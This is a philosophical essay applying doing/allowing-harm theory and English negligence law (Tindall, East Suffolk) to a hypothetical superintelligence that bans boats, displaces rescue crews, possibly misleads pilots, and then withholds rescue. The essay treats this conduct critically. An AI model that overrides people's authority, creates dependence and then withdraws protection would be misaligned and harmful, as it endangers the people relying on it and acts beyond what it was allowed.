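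Even if enabling harm is a kind of allowing harm, it may be harder to justify than other kinds. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that it is, partly by appealing to cases in which people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place or that someone will provide one. Suppose a family built a house on low ground because a lifeboat station was nearby. Someone who closes the station exposes them to a danger they had taken reasonable care to avoid, unlike a passer-by who doesn't help them. If the family gets years of notice and help to move, they have little cause for this complaint.

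### Who provided the barrier

McMahan argues that removing protection sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it. Removal counts as merely allowing harm only if the person who removes the protection also provided it, and it either needs more from him to continue or is not yet operating. In such a case he stops helping, whereas otherwise he takes away protection that did not depend on him.

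On McMahan's account, the superintelligence did harm if it banned the boats or shut the crews down, because the fishermen provided the boats and the region provided the crews. The other two factors don't change this. A rescue service needs fuel and wages every month, but the superintelligence wasn't supplying them.

McMahan also accepts that one person can act for another. A doctor who switches off a respirator with official sanction merely allows the patient to die, but an intruder who switches it off kills him. This gives the superintelligence a partial defence. If the regional council decides to close its rescue service and asks the superintelligence to carry out the closure, the council is withdrawing its own aid and the superintelligence is acting for it. But the defence needs a real decision by the council, so it wouldn't cover a closure that the superintelligence ordered and the council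 approved because it couldn't refuse.

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that McMahan lets moral judgement into what should be a neutral classification. McMahan says that aid can still depend on the provider when no further action is needed to keep it going, as long as it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". But saying that resources properly belong to someone implies that he may rightfully use them. The article argues that McMahan ends up calling a withdrawal "letting die" because he already thinks it permissible.

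The article proposes a test that doesn't depend on ownership. Roughly, you let something happen if it would happen unless you caused some change, and you knowingly chose not to cause one. A person who removes a working barrier does cause a change, so she causes the death, whoever owned the barrier. On this test, banning boats counts as causing deaths, and so would scrapping boats the superintelligence had built itself. But the article also holds that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, so classifying these acts as killing wouldn't raise the standard the superintelligence has to meet.

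### Whether a rescue service belongs to the people it protects

Woollard explicitly makes ownership central to her account. In one case she discusses, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car stands in its path. Bob has been bitten by a poisonous snake and needs to get to hospital, so he drives the car away and the boulder hits Victor. Woollard says that Bob merely allows the harm if the car is his, but does harm if it is Victor's, even though his movements are the same.

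Her explanation starts from Foot's sequences. The fact that a boulder is rolling is suited to be part of a sequence, while the absence of a wall in its way is normally only a background condition. An agent does harm if a fact about her behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if all the relevant facts about her behaviour are background conditions. But if a barrier belonged to the victim, its absence becomes part of the sequence that harms him.

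Woollard thinks McMahan asks the wrong question about whether a barrier sustains itself. Suppose your money sits in an account that sends its interest to the village every month, and the villagers have lived on it for over a year. The aid is operating and needs nothing more from you. Yet if you take your money back, Woollard thinks you still merely allow harm, because the money is yours. (Her claim that people's bodies and property must belong to them is also the basis of her defence of the permission to allow harm.)

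The fishermen's boats and anything people bought for their own protection are easy cases for her account. A superintelligence that confiscates a family's dinghy does what Bob does when he takes Victor's car. A public rescue service is harder to classify, because a woman on a flooded roof doesn't own the lifeboat. She can't sell it, lend it or stop the council from replacing it with a helicopter.

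*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review by Blair (2015), sets out the wider test in Woollard's book. Removing a barrier is doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim, if it belongs to someone else who has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim, or if the victim has a claim to it that isn't based on need. The last condition has to exclude need because otherwise the starving villagers would have a claim to your income, and you would do harm by keeping it.

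Residents can have several such claims to their rescue service. They paid for it through their taxes, the law may promise it to them, and they share in it as members of the community that set it up. Because these claims are collective, the community may still close the service by its own procedures, just as villagers may vote to fill in their well. But an outsider who fills in the well without asking harms them.

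The condition about authorisation covers people who have no share in the service. A tourist has paid no local taxes and has no vote, but it would be absurd if closing the lifeboat station counted as doing harm to residents and merely allowing harm to her. The council meant its lifeboats for anyone in the water, so it had authorised them to protect her too. The same applies to helicopter crews from a neighbouring region.

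A superintelligence might try to get round this by buying the rescue company and then scrapping its boats. If the company had a contract to protect the region, the residents keep their claim to that protection whoever owns the company. Scrapping the boats is then not like Bob driving off in his own car, even though the superintelligence owns them. If there was no contract and no public duty, the purchase does seem to turn doing harm into allowing it, which I think counts against Woollard's account.

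Blair raises a different worry, about Woollard's view that an absence is also part of the sequence when it runs contrary to what we normally presuppose. Woollard uses this to explain why Foot's absent actor spoils the performance, and why someone who sucks the oxygen out of a room kills the people in it. Blair imagines a war zone where bombs that remove the oxygen have been in use for years. The lack of oxygen no longer surprises anyone there, but those who set off the bombs still kill people. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence shouldn't be able to improve its moral position by displacing rescuers so widely that people stop expecting any. Who had a claim to the service doesn't depend on what people are used to, so that part of Woollard's account is safer to rely on.

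### A third category

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to classify all these cases as either doing harm or allowing it. Matthew Hanser calls them cases of preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is different from allowing harm but no worse, other things being equal. It is worse, in his view, if the victim needed resources that didn't belong to the agent. So for Hanser, keeping the fishermen ashore is harder to justify than failing to rescue someone, and his view is close to McMahan's in practice.

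Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, describes such cases as denials of resources and argues that they are morally distinct, whether or not we also count them as doing or allowing harm. He holds that rights against being harmed don't depend on politics, but that a political society can decide how to distribute resources. A lawful council makes such a decision when it moves money from lifeboats to hospitals, but a superintelligence that closes the lifeboat station would need to show that it had the authority to decide how to distribute those resources.

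Barry and Øverland call the third category enabling harm and distinguish it by two features. In a clear case of doing harm, the agent is relevant to the harm through something she did, and a complete causal process links her action to the harm. A clear case of allowing harm has neither feature, and enabling has only the first. They rank enabling between the other two, so someone who has enabled harm must sacrifice more to protect the people in danger than someone who merely allows it, but less than someone who does it. A superintelligence sacrifices almost nothing by rescuing people, so the ranking matters here mainly if we also weigh against rescue the loss of people's chance to run their own lives.

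They support the category partly with an experiment. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) gave American volunteers on the online platform MTurk short stories about a cart that rolls downhill and injures a man called Tom. In Push, John pushes the cart. In Stayback, John could stop it with a rock but doesn't. In Interpose, John puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape, and in Remove, he takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart. Each story had a culpable version, in which John knew about the danger and could easily have avoided the harm, and an innocent version, in which he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to.

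The researchers ran three studies with 240 participants each. Every participant read only one of the eight versions, so 30 people judged each version in each study. In one study, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In another, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the last, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Story | "Doing", with two choices | Doing / allowing / enabling, with three choices | John should compensate Tom (average, 1 to 7) |
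|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 83% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 57% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback, culpable | 10% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, innocent | 7% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose, culpable | 60% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 40% | 7% / 17% / 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 63% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 20% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |

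When participants could choose only "doing" or "allowing", judgements of Interpose and Remove fell between those of Push and Stayback. When the researchers added "enabling" as a third choice, it became the most common answer for both, but in the culpable version of Remove it led "doing" by only one participant. On compensation, if John knowingly removed the rock, people treated him much like someone who does harm, and if he removed it innocently, they treated him much like someone who allows harm.

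I'd be careful about treating this as evidence of a settled third category. More than half of the people who read the innocent version of Push also called it enabling, even though philosophers regard Push as a clear case of doing harm. Some participants may have chosen "enabling" as a milder word for an accident, whether or not John had removed a barrier. The compensation results look more useful, but groups of 30 are too small to show that people regard two kinds of conduct as equally bad.

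Which version fits the superintelligence depends on what it knew when it banned the boats. If it already planned to hold back in some later flood, it resembles the John who knows the cart is coming. If it sincerely expected to rescue everyone forever, it is closer to the innocent John. But because it forecasts so well, it could probably have been expected to foresee a change of policy.

Woollard agrees with Barry and Øverland that enabling harm differs morally from standing by, although she still counts enabling as a kind of allowing. Her criticisms in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019) are mainly about their two features. Barry and Øverland explain a complete causal process through the transfer or release of physical energy, as when a push sets a cart rolling. Woollard objects that passing a law can also be part of an unbroken sequence, even though no energy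 moves from the legislature to the people the law harms. Barry and Øverland had said they weren't trying to cover such cases. A ban on boats is one of these cases, so their account must be extended before it can classify the most straightforward kind of displacement.

She also asks how to identify the relevant fact about what an agent did. This matters when a superintelligence outcompetes a rescue service, because it is true both that it rescued people during ten floods and that it didn't leave any work for the human crews. If the relevant fact is the first, an action, this is a case of enabling, but if it is the second, an inaction, this is a case of allowing.

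Finally, Woollard thinks that Barry and Øverland overlook people's claims to a barrier. The rock in the experiment belonged to nobody, and she wonders whether people would disagree as much if Bob drove off in Victor's car. She applies the point to trade agreements that leave poor countries worse off. To judge whether rich countries contribute to poverty in this way, we have to ask who had a claim to the protection the agreement removed. The same question applies to a region that has lost its lifeboats.

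### The routes compared

The first column of the table covers a ban on private boats and the seizure of rescue crews against the region's will. The second covers services that closed or lost their skills because the superintelligence did the job better. The third covers rescuers who turned back because the superintelligence had arrived.

| Account | Banning or seizing a working service | Outcompeting it | Arriving first |
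|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Bennett | Doing | Doing, if taken literally | Doing, if taken literally |
| Foot, Rickless | Allowing | Allowing at most | Allowing at most |
| McMahan | Doing | The council withdraws its own aid | The rescuers withdraw their own aid |
| Woollard | Doing, if the victims had a claim to the service or its owners meant it for them | Usually neither, if the council chose freely | Depends on whether the rescuers chose freely |
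| Hanser, Hall | A third category, harder to justify when the service wasn't the superintelligence's | Probably outside the category | Unclear |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling, if the account extends to laws and orders | Enabling or allowing, depending on the relevant fact | Enabling or allowing, depending on the relevant fact |

All these philosophers except Foot and Rickless give us reason to deny that forcibly dismantling a working service that other people provide is "merely allowing" harm. They disagree about whether it is doing harm or something in between, but on most of their views it is harder to justify than failing to rescue someone. Bennett is the main exception, since he gave the distinction between doing and allowing harm no weight. Even on Foot's account, the superintelligence may be doing harm, because Woollard suggests that Foot should treat removing a barrier that belongs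 to the victim as sustaining the harmful sequence.

The accounts disagree about outcompeting because other people make the decisive choice. Woollard notes in *If This Is My Body* that we don't usually say someone has done or allowed a harm if the sequence leading to it ran wholly through another person's independent will. The council cut its own budget when it could have kept a reserve of trained crews. If it had good information and a real choice, the superintelligence did nothing to the region by doing its job well. If the superintelligence drafted the budget, or assured the council that it would always be there, the council's will looks much less independent.

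The helicopter pilots who turn back have only minutes to decide, and they reasonably believe that the superintelligence's craft are coming to help. If the craft are coming to rescue people, nobody has a complaint. But if the superintelligence sends them only to observe, knowing how the pilots will interpret this, it uses a false impression to keep rescuers away. The pilots' own decision to turn back is a poor excuse for this. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* gives this kind of reliance as a reason to judge enabling more strictly.

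In most real cases, a superintelligence would remove some protection itself and others would freely withdraw the rest, so each share of the loss has to be classified separately. Suppose 600 people die whom the old services would have saved. Fishermen in private boats would have rescued 200 of them and the council's crews the other 400, but the superintelligence banned the boats and the council freely cut its crews. Taken literally, Quinn's test implies that the superintelligence did harm to all 600. On Foot's account, it did harm to none of them. On McMahan's and Woollard's accounts, it did harm to the 200, and its responsibility for the other 400 deaths depends on what it owed people after the council cut its crews.

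The superintelligence couldn't defend itself over the 200 deaths by pointing out that it also did nothing on the day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* report Sarah McGrath's argument that some behaviour involves both doing and allowing harm, and add that such behaviour doesn't count as allowing when we ask which standard of justification applies. If we judge the ban and the later inaction as one course of conduct, the superintelligence both did and allowed harm, so it didn't merely allow those deaths.

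## Withdrawing the replacement later

Defenders of the superintelligence could concede that it was wrong to ban the boats and ask us to consider only the day of the eleventh flood. On that day it took nothing from anyone. It chose not to send its own craft, which it had built and run for ten floods. Ending your own help looks like the clearest case of letting someone die without killing them.

### Ending one's own aid

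McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, focused on such cases. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, quotes one of them to defend doctors who withdraw treatment. In it, a Dutch boy sees a dike starting to crack and sticks his finger in the hole. After waiting hours for help that never comes, he gets bored and hungry, pulls his finger out and leaves, and the flood kills many people in the town. It would be odd to say that the boy flooded the town. In Aborted Rescue, another of McMahan's cases, a rescuer pushes away a drowning man who has panicked and is about to drown them both. McMahan thinks it absurd that the attempt to help could make the rescuer a killer.

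The boy and the rescuer each stop providing their own protection, which needed more effort from them, so on McMahan's account they merely allow the deaths. The superintelligence's craft also need fuel and repairs in every flood. If we look only at the eleventh flood, the superintelligence's defenders seem to be right that it merely allows all 700 deaths.

But the defence fails because McMahan's article required that the agent not be causally responsible for the other person's need for aid. A boy who had drilled the hole himself couldn't excuse the flood on the grounds that he had only removed his own finger. McMahan later relaxed the condition, as *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* explains. Suppose you infect a man with a deadly disease, connect him to your own body to keep him alive, and then disconnect yourself. On McMahan's later view, disconnecting yourself is still letting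 him die, but it lets your earlier act of infecting him "develop into a killing", so you have killed him by infecting him.

The superintelligence didn't cause the rain, but it is one of the reasons why people on the roofs need its craft.

### The reply from Persson and Savulescu

In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that withdrawing aid ever counts as letting someone die, even when the aid is your own. They hold that withdrawing it causes the death, because it changes the existing course of events.

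They test McMahan's view on an aquarium. A man who breeds fish in a tank and then takes them out withdraws water that he provided, so on McMahan's view he lets them die, whereas someone who takes fish out of the sea kills them. If one sea fish had slipped into the tank, the man who emptied it would kill that fish and let all the others die. In their other example, you keep a shelter warm during a blizzard by feeding a fire. If you walk out into the snow and freeze, you cause your own death, but if you stay inside and stop adding wood, you let yourself die.

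Persson and Savulescu make the same distinction in the case of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993, the Law Lords allowed doctors to remove his feeding tube and regarded this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu think removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing the bag of nutrition when it ran out would have let him die.

This reply damages the superintelligence's defence less than it first seems to. If the superintelligence sends out its craft afresh for each flood, then not sending them is like not putting wood on the fire, and even Persson and Savulescu should call it letting people die. If it recalls craft that are already on their way, or switches off pumps that are keeping a street dry, it causes deaths. The superintelligence could therefore improve its position by designing all its protection to lapse unless renewed every morning. That result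 is awkward for anyone who thinks the distinction between causing deaths and letting people die matters morally, but it needn't trouble Persson and Savulescu, who don't think it does.

They also separate causing a death from killing. When someone withdraws aid and the patient dies of an underlying disease, they say the disease kills the patient and the person who withdrew the aid causes it to do so. But a withdrawal that creates a new cause of death is a killing. In their case Shock, a patient's body adapts so thoroughly to a drug supplied by a machine that when the supply stops, he dies of shock and not of his disease. A superintelligence would do something similar if it dammed the river for ten years and then opened the gates, sending down a wave higher than any natural flood. Ordinary dependence doesn't create a new cause of death. If people drown because they trusted the superintelligence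 and sold their boats, they drown in water that would have threatened them anyway.

Bronner replies that Persson and Savulescu use "cause" in the wrong sense. In one sense, an act causes a death if it makes the difference between life and death. In a narrower sense, someone causes a death only if she does it and doesn't merely allow it. A doctor who writes an order not to resuscitate a patient performs an act that makes this difference, yet even philosophers who say that withdrawing treatment causes death don't accuse her of killing him. Bronner also imagines a doctor who is stopping a man's bleeding by holding her fingers in his bullet wounds. He demands that she stop touching him, and she takes her fingers out.

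These examples show that an act can determine whether someone dies without being a killing. They give weaker support to the superintelligence's case, because the patients don't want the help, while nobody on the flooded roofs has refused any. Bronner also admits that some withdrawals are hard to classify. If you take your hand from under a drowning swimmer's head, you stop helping her, but if you haul her ashore and throw her back, you do much more than that. Switching off a respirator could resemble either, and Bronner reports that McMahan was ambivalent about it. Bronner thinks that turning off a patient's artificial heart is killing, even if stopping other treatment isn't.

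These difficulties do little to show that the superintelligence kills people by not sending its craft. Taken by itself, that decision allows deaths, but its defenders have to consider it together with the fact that the superintelligence had replaced other protectors.

### Two nets

A woman is clinging to the ledge of a burning building. A firefighter has put a self-standing net beneath her and gone to help elsewhere. A man carries the firefighter's net away and stands under the ledge with his own net, which he has to hold up. When the woman falls, he lets go of it, and she dies.

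He can defend each thing he did. When he took the firefighter's net away, he hurt nobody, because his own net was there to catch her. When he let go, he, like the Dutch boy, only stopped giving aid that was his own and required his effort. So he says he never harmed her.

If this defence worked, anyone could use it. In Burning Building (Enemy), the jumper's enemy kills him by taking away the firefighter's net. By this defence, the enemy would not have killed the jumper if he had put a second net in its place, held it there for ten seconds and then dropped it. It is hard to believe that this extra step would have made his act anything less than killing.

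The defence is wrong to judge the removal of the firefighter's net only by its effects before the man let go. Removing that net was safe as long as he held up the other one, which was up to him. When he let go, the woman died partly because he had removed the firefighter's net, which would have caught her. On McMahan's account, removing a self-standing net that somebody else provided is doing harm if someone dies as a result.

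The man did harm by taking the firefighter's net away, although nobody could have known this until he dropped his own. Dropping it still counts as allowing harm, but it also made the removal of the firefighter's net fatal, so we don't have to claim that two innocent acts add up to a killing.

Frances Kamm's reason for thinking that letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing counts against the man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks this is partly because the victim loses only life that she would have had with the agent's help at that time. This is true of the woman when the man lets go, since no other net is left. But Kamm thinks it matters because people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of the agent's current efforts, and the woman had the firefighter's net independently of this man until he took it away.

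Real withdrawals of aid don't always involve a first net. *Humanitarian Aid for Minerals* cites a Boston University model suggesting that nearly 800,000 people may have died within a year of the United States' early 2025 cuts to its aid agency, USAID, though it adds that estimates vary. The United States was ending its own aid, so McMahan and his critics would disagree about whether it caused or allowed those deaths. To use the argument from the two nets, a critic would also have to show that American programmes had displaced clinics that others would have run.

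### Letting oneself do harm

If taking away the firefighter's net was doing harm, then the man who drops his own net does what philosophers call "letting oneself do harm." In Jason Hanna's simpler example, Poisoner, a woman this morning put a lethal poison in a teapot from which one person drinks every afternoon. If she doesn't warn him now, he will drink the tea and die. By keeping quiet, she lets what she did this morning become a killing, though keeping quiet isn't itself killing him. In Persson's example, Spasm, someone with her finger on a trigger feels a spasm coming on. If she doesn't suppress it, her finger will contract and the gun will kill a man called Vic.

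Hanna uses two choices, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to compare such conduct with doing harm and with merely allowing it. In one, the poisoner has time either to warn her victim or to save five strangers from drowning. If she would merely be allowing harm whether she failed to warn the victim or failed to save the strangers, she should save the five. Yet it seems that she has to warn her victim.

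In the other choice, five people are about to drink from the poisoned pot, and she can reach them only by driving along a narrow mountain path and over an unconscious man. It seems impermissible for her to drive over him. But if keeping quiet were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one, and she should drive over him. Letting oneself do harm therefore appears harder to justify than merely allowing harm, but easier to justify than doing it.

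This would mean that a superintelligence with only one rescue craft should save a person stranded by its own ban on boats before five people in a region where it had never intervened. But it would be wrong for it to open a sluice and drown a bystander to reach five people stranded by the ban.

Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. It requires us to care more about what we do now than about the results of what we did before, which he finds mysterious. It also requires us to care more about harm that comes from us than about harm from elsewhere, which he says has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". Hanna, in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015), also argues that the most promising explanations are hard to defend.

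Persson's complaint is serious when helping your own victims means abandoning other people. Few would want the superintelligence to leave 5,000 strangers to drown so that it could save one person whom its ban had stranded. In the flood case, however, it can save all 1,000 people without letting anyone else drown. The argument against the superintelligence needs only the claim that it has more reason than a newcomer would to rescue people whose boats it took away.

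Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* offers a reason to accept that claim. If you wrong people by putting them at risk, you have a special obligation to prevent or repair the harm. Such obligations can require you to help your own victims before strangers, but they don't permit you to kill innocent people to do so. This fits both of Hanna's choices. Unruh tentatively classifies letting oneself do harm as an unusual kind of allowing harm, and these obligations add moral weight to it. She considers a third category, "dallowing", but resists it because it wouldn't settle how much justification such conduct needs.

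Her explanation also fits the flood case better than Poisoner does, because a superintelligence that bans boats only removes people's protection against a danger, while a poisoner creates one. On Foot's account, the ban merely enabled harm, so a superintelligence that later holds back isn't letting itself *do* harm. The obligation Unruh describes arises if the ban wronged people by exposing them to danger, whether or not it merely enabled harm.

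### Longer chains

Hanna's poisoner has a few hours to change the outcome, but real harms can take decades. Unruh points out that a government may get many chances to prevent the damage from coal-fired power stations it pays for. If it still fails to act 50 years later, she thinks it lets itself do harm, even though different people now run it. Similarly, a city council that bought faulty railway switches and won't replace them lets itself do harm when a train runs out of control. A pressure group that had no part in buying the switches, but could have made the council replace them, only allows the harm.

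An agent can also take away its own chance to intervene. In Hanna's Two Buttons case, an agent has put five people in danger. Pressing one button will save them but kill someone else, and pressing a second will undo the effects of the first. Unruh's Third Button builds on this case by letting the agent disable the second button in advance, so that she can't change her mind. Unruh thinks it is unclear whether the agent should press the second button, but argues that if she should, she shouldn't disable it.

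Suppose the superintelligence knows that it will be tempted to rescue people in the eleventh flood, and scraps its craft a month before. When the water rises, it can no longer save anyone, so strictly speaking it isn't withholding rescue. By Unruh's reasoning, this doesn't excuse it. If it had a duty to make up for the missing boats, it broke that duty when it scrapped the craft.

### Planned, unforeseen or a generation later

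Suppose the superintelligence planned from the start to ban the boats, rescue everyone for ten floods and then stop. When it issued the ban, it knew that people would face the eleventh flood without boats, so it can't excuse the ban by saying that it swapped one safe arrangement for another. The plan doesn't change what caused the deaths, because people would still have had no boats if the superintelligence had only decided later to stop.

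Unruh thinks we can have such duties even before we wrong anyone. Someone who tends to drive when drunk should order a taxi before she starts drinking, even if it is expensive. A superintelligence that expects to stop rescuing people should likewise leave them their boats, or at least give them notice.

The superintelligence might have sincerely expected to rescue everyone forever and only later become convinced that people needed to face danger. Unruh discusses a woman who blamelessly poisons a group's tea because one of them had mislabeled a jar of arsenic. Once she learns what is in the tea, she should still help them before she helps strangers. The superintelligence's good faith makes it less blameworthy for the ban, but it knew before the eleventh flood that the boats were missing because of its order. If its rescue craft had instead broken down without warning, it would not have withheld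 rescue and would have to answer only for the ban.

If 60 years pass between the ban and the eleventh flood, most of the people on the roofs may never have seen a private boat, and their families' old fishing boats would have rotted. Unruh assumes that we can harm people who don't yet exist, which she calls plausible but controversial. A superintelligence that has run the region throughout remains the same agent at least as clearly as her government does. A new system that replaced it and had no part in the ban might look more like the pressure group.

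That comparison works only if the ban has ended. If it is still in force, whoever enforces it is keeping people off the water today, however long ago it began. If the superintelligence lifted it 40 years ago and people could have bought boats but chose not to, that choice partly explains why they have none. The estimate of 600 also becomes less reliable over time, because nobody can say how good the old services would be after 60 years.

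### The 600 and the 100

The old services would have saved 600 of the 700 people who died. If the superintelligence closed those services by force, it is in the same position as the man with two nets. On McMahan's and Woollard's accounts, closing them was doing harm, and the closure became fatal when the superintelligence stayed away in the eleventh flood. Even someone who prefers Foot's account can agree with Unruh that the superintelligence owed these people more than a newcomer would have.

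The result is different for anyone who lost protection because the council freely cut its own crews. In that case the superintelligence did not remove the original protection, and its later withdrawal is more like the Dutch boy taking his finger out of the dike. It can say that it merely allowed those deaths, unless it had taken on responsibility for the people who relied on it.

The same is true of the 100 people whom the old services would also have failed to save. They lost only the help that the superintelligence would have given, so closing the services did not make them worse off. But the classification may matter less than its defenders hope. In a passage reproduced on the page *doing and allowing*, McMahan finds it hard to believe that how an agent contributes to an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself.

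In practice, nobody can tell the 600 from the 100, so each of the 700 had about an 86% chance of being someone the old services would have saved. Unruh considers a woman who isn't sure whether she put arsenic or sugar in a pot of tea, and who can either pour the tea away or save five strangers who have swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks she may pour the tea away even if she is only 75% certain it contains arsenic. If such odds are enough to justify leaving strangers to die, they are surely enough to require a rescue that takes the superintelligence almost no effort. So to leave any of the 700 in the water, it needs a reason that would justify leaving one of the 600.

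## How courts treat someone who displaces a rescuer

English judges have had to decide whether someone who displaces a rescuer and then leaves is liable for the harm that follows. Their starting point resembles the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly, requires us to take care not to make matters worse for others, but generally doesn't require us to benefit them, which includes protecting them from dangers we didn't create. Leggatt and Burrows (2024), in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, explained for the UK Supreme Court that this rule applies equally to public authorities and private people. A fire brigade that carelessly gets lost on its way to a fire owes the householder no compensation, and neither does a neighbour who gets lost on the way to help.

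The rule has exceptions, including one for a defendant who has assumed responsibility for someone's safety. A court may reject a claim while criticising the defendant's conduct. Leggatt and Burrows called the conduct of the police in *Tindall* "a serious dereliction of their public duty", but ruled that the police were not liable in negligence. Burrows (2025), in *Omissions in the Tort of Negligence*, a talk for law students, left open whether public authorities should have wider liability than individuals for failing to protect people.

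### A sea wall and a sprinkler system

In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a very high tide broke a sea wall and flooded the claimants' land. The board, a public authority with the power to repair the wall, worked so badly that the flooding lasted 178 days, when competent work would have ended it in 14. The House of Lords held that the board was not liable, because the sea had flooded the land and would have done just as much damage if the board had stayed away. Viscount Simon, one of the judges, added that the board would have been liable if its clumsy work had flooded more land or made the flood last longer than it would have without the board.

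The Court of Appeal decided three claims against fire brigades together in *Capital and Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997). In the Hampshire case, firefighters turned off the sprinklers in a burning building, and the fire spread and destroyed it. The trial judge found that the building would have survived if they had left the sprinklers on, so the brigade was liable. In the London case, a brigade came to some small fires that were already out and left without checking the adjacent premises, where a fire later broke out. In the West Yorkshire case, a chapel burned down because the brigade couldn't get enough water from nearby hydrants. Neither the London nor the West Yorkshire brigade was liable, because the owners were no worse off than if the brigades had never come.

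The court explained the Hampshire decision by imagining different facts in *East Suffolk*. In this version, the landowner builds a temporary wall that confines the water to a small area, and the board carelessly destroys it while repairing the main wall. The board would have to pay for the extra flooding unless it could prove that the land would have flooded anyway.

Leggatt and Burrows concluded from these cases that the baseline is what would have happened if the defendant had never taken up the activity. In the flood case, the old services would have carried on and 600 of the 700 would have lived. They also said that courts should look at the defendant's activity as a whole. A driver who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake has made matters worse, even though forgetting it is in one sense only a failure to act, because the car wouldn't have rolled into anyone if she had never driven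 it there. A defender who asks us to consider only the day of the eleventh flood makes the same mistake as someone who considers only the handbrake.

But the result depends on where an activity begins, and the judges gave no general rule for deciding that. *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004) suggests a way to decide. A highway authority had painted the word "slow" on a road before a sharp crest, and the paint later disappeared. The House of Lords held that the authority had no duty to repaint it, because the road had only returned to its condition before the authority acted. When the superintelligence stopped sending its craft, the flooded region did not return to its earlier condition, because it had lost most of its own rescuers.

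### Black ice on the A413

At about 4.30 on the morning of 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on the A413 in Buckinghamshire, and his car rolled into a ditch. He had worked as a road gritter for ten years, and he realised that the ice was an imminent danger to other drivers. He waved at a van and other traffic to make them stop or slow down, then phoned the police and told them about the ice. He didn't try to flag anyone down during the 13-minute call.

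Three police officers arrived just after five o'clock, and fire and ambulance crews came at about the same time. Kendall told the officers about the ice, and a firefighter said that another car was sure to end up where his had. Kendall, who had pains in his back and neck, left in an ambulance. The officers put out a "police slow" sign, swept up the debris and asked for a gritter without saying that it was urgent. At 5.26 they drove away and took the sign with them. About 20 minutes later, Carl Bird lost control of his car on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

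A disciplinary tribunal found two of the officers guilty of misconduct and the third guilty of gross misconduct. Tindall's widow, Valerie, also sued the police for negligence. Her lawyers argued that the officers had made matters worse, because Kendall would have kept warning drivers if the police had never come. The police asked the courts to dismiss her claim without a trial, so the judges had to assume that he would have. The High Court refused, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim in 2022, and all five Supreme Court judges upheld the dismissal in October 2024.

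The Court of Appeal had reasoned that the police did nothing to make Kendall leave, and that he chose to go because of his own assumption about what they would do next. The Supreme Court reached the same result, but its reasoning is much less favourable to anyone who displaces a rescuer. For the first time, it accepted what the textbook writers Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw call the "interference principle". Under this principle, if A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help to avoid some harm, and that something A did has put off or stopped another person from helping B, then A must take reasonable steps to give B that help.

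Leggatt and Burrows regarded this as an ordinary case of making matters worse, not an exception to the general rule. They saw no material difference between diverting an object that would have protected someone, such as a sprinkler system, and diverting a person who would have done so.

The judges also rejected two defences that a superintelligence might borrow. The police pointed out that they had never told Kendall to stop warning drivers or to leave. The judges answered that it was enough that the arrival of the police had this effect, since anyone in his position would naturally expect them to take charge. The police also argued that nothing they had done before he left was careless. The judges answered that the police would still be negligent if their activity as a whole created a danger and they failed to take reasonable steps to remove it. So a defendant who takes over from a rescuer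 blamelessly, intending to help, can still be liable for leaving, and these judges would probably have little sympathy for the man with two nets.

The court also rejected an earlier decision about rescue at sea. In *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), the coastguard sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area during a search for a party of canoeists, and four children died of hypothermia. The judge dismissed the claim. He thought it would be nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the navy's helicopter but not its own. Leggatt and Burrows disagreed, because the coastguard and the navy were separate legal persons. A coastguard that misdirects its own helicopter provides a poor service, but one that misdirects the navy's deprives the canoeists of somebody else's help.

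### Why the claim failed

Valerie Tindall lost because the police didn't know they had displaced a rescuer. Kendall never told the officers that he had been warning other drivers or meant to continue. At most, he told the call handler that he had tried to flag down a van, which is what an injured man would do to get help for himself. The police regarded him as a victim and had no reason to think he was a rescuer. Leggatt and Burrows said that even if the officers had forced him to go to hospital, they would have owed other drivers no duty on this ground, because they could not have foreseen that he would otherwise have protected anyone.

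Her lawyers also argued that the fire crew would have stayed and made the road safe if the police had not been there. The court found no evidence that the crew regarded this as their job, or that the police should have known they were displacing the crew. The lawyers' other argument was that the police had taken control of the scene. But Kendall's car was 184 metres from where the two men died, and the police had done nothing about the ice, so they could hardly be said to have taken control of the scene.

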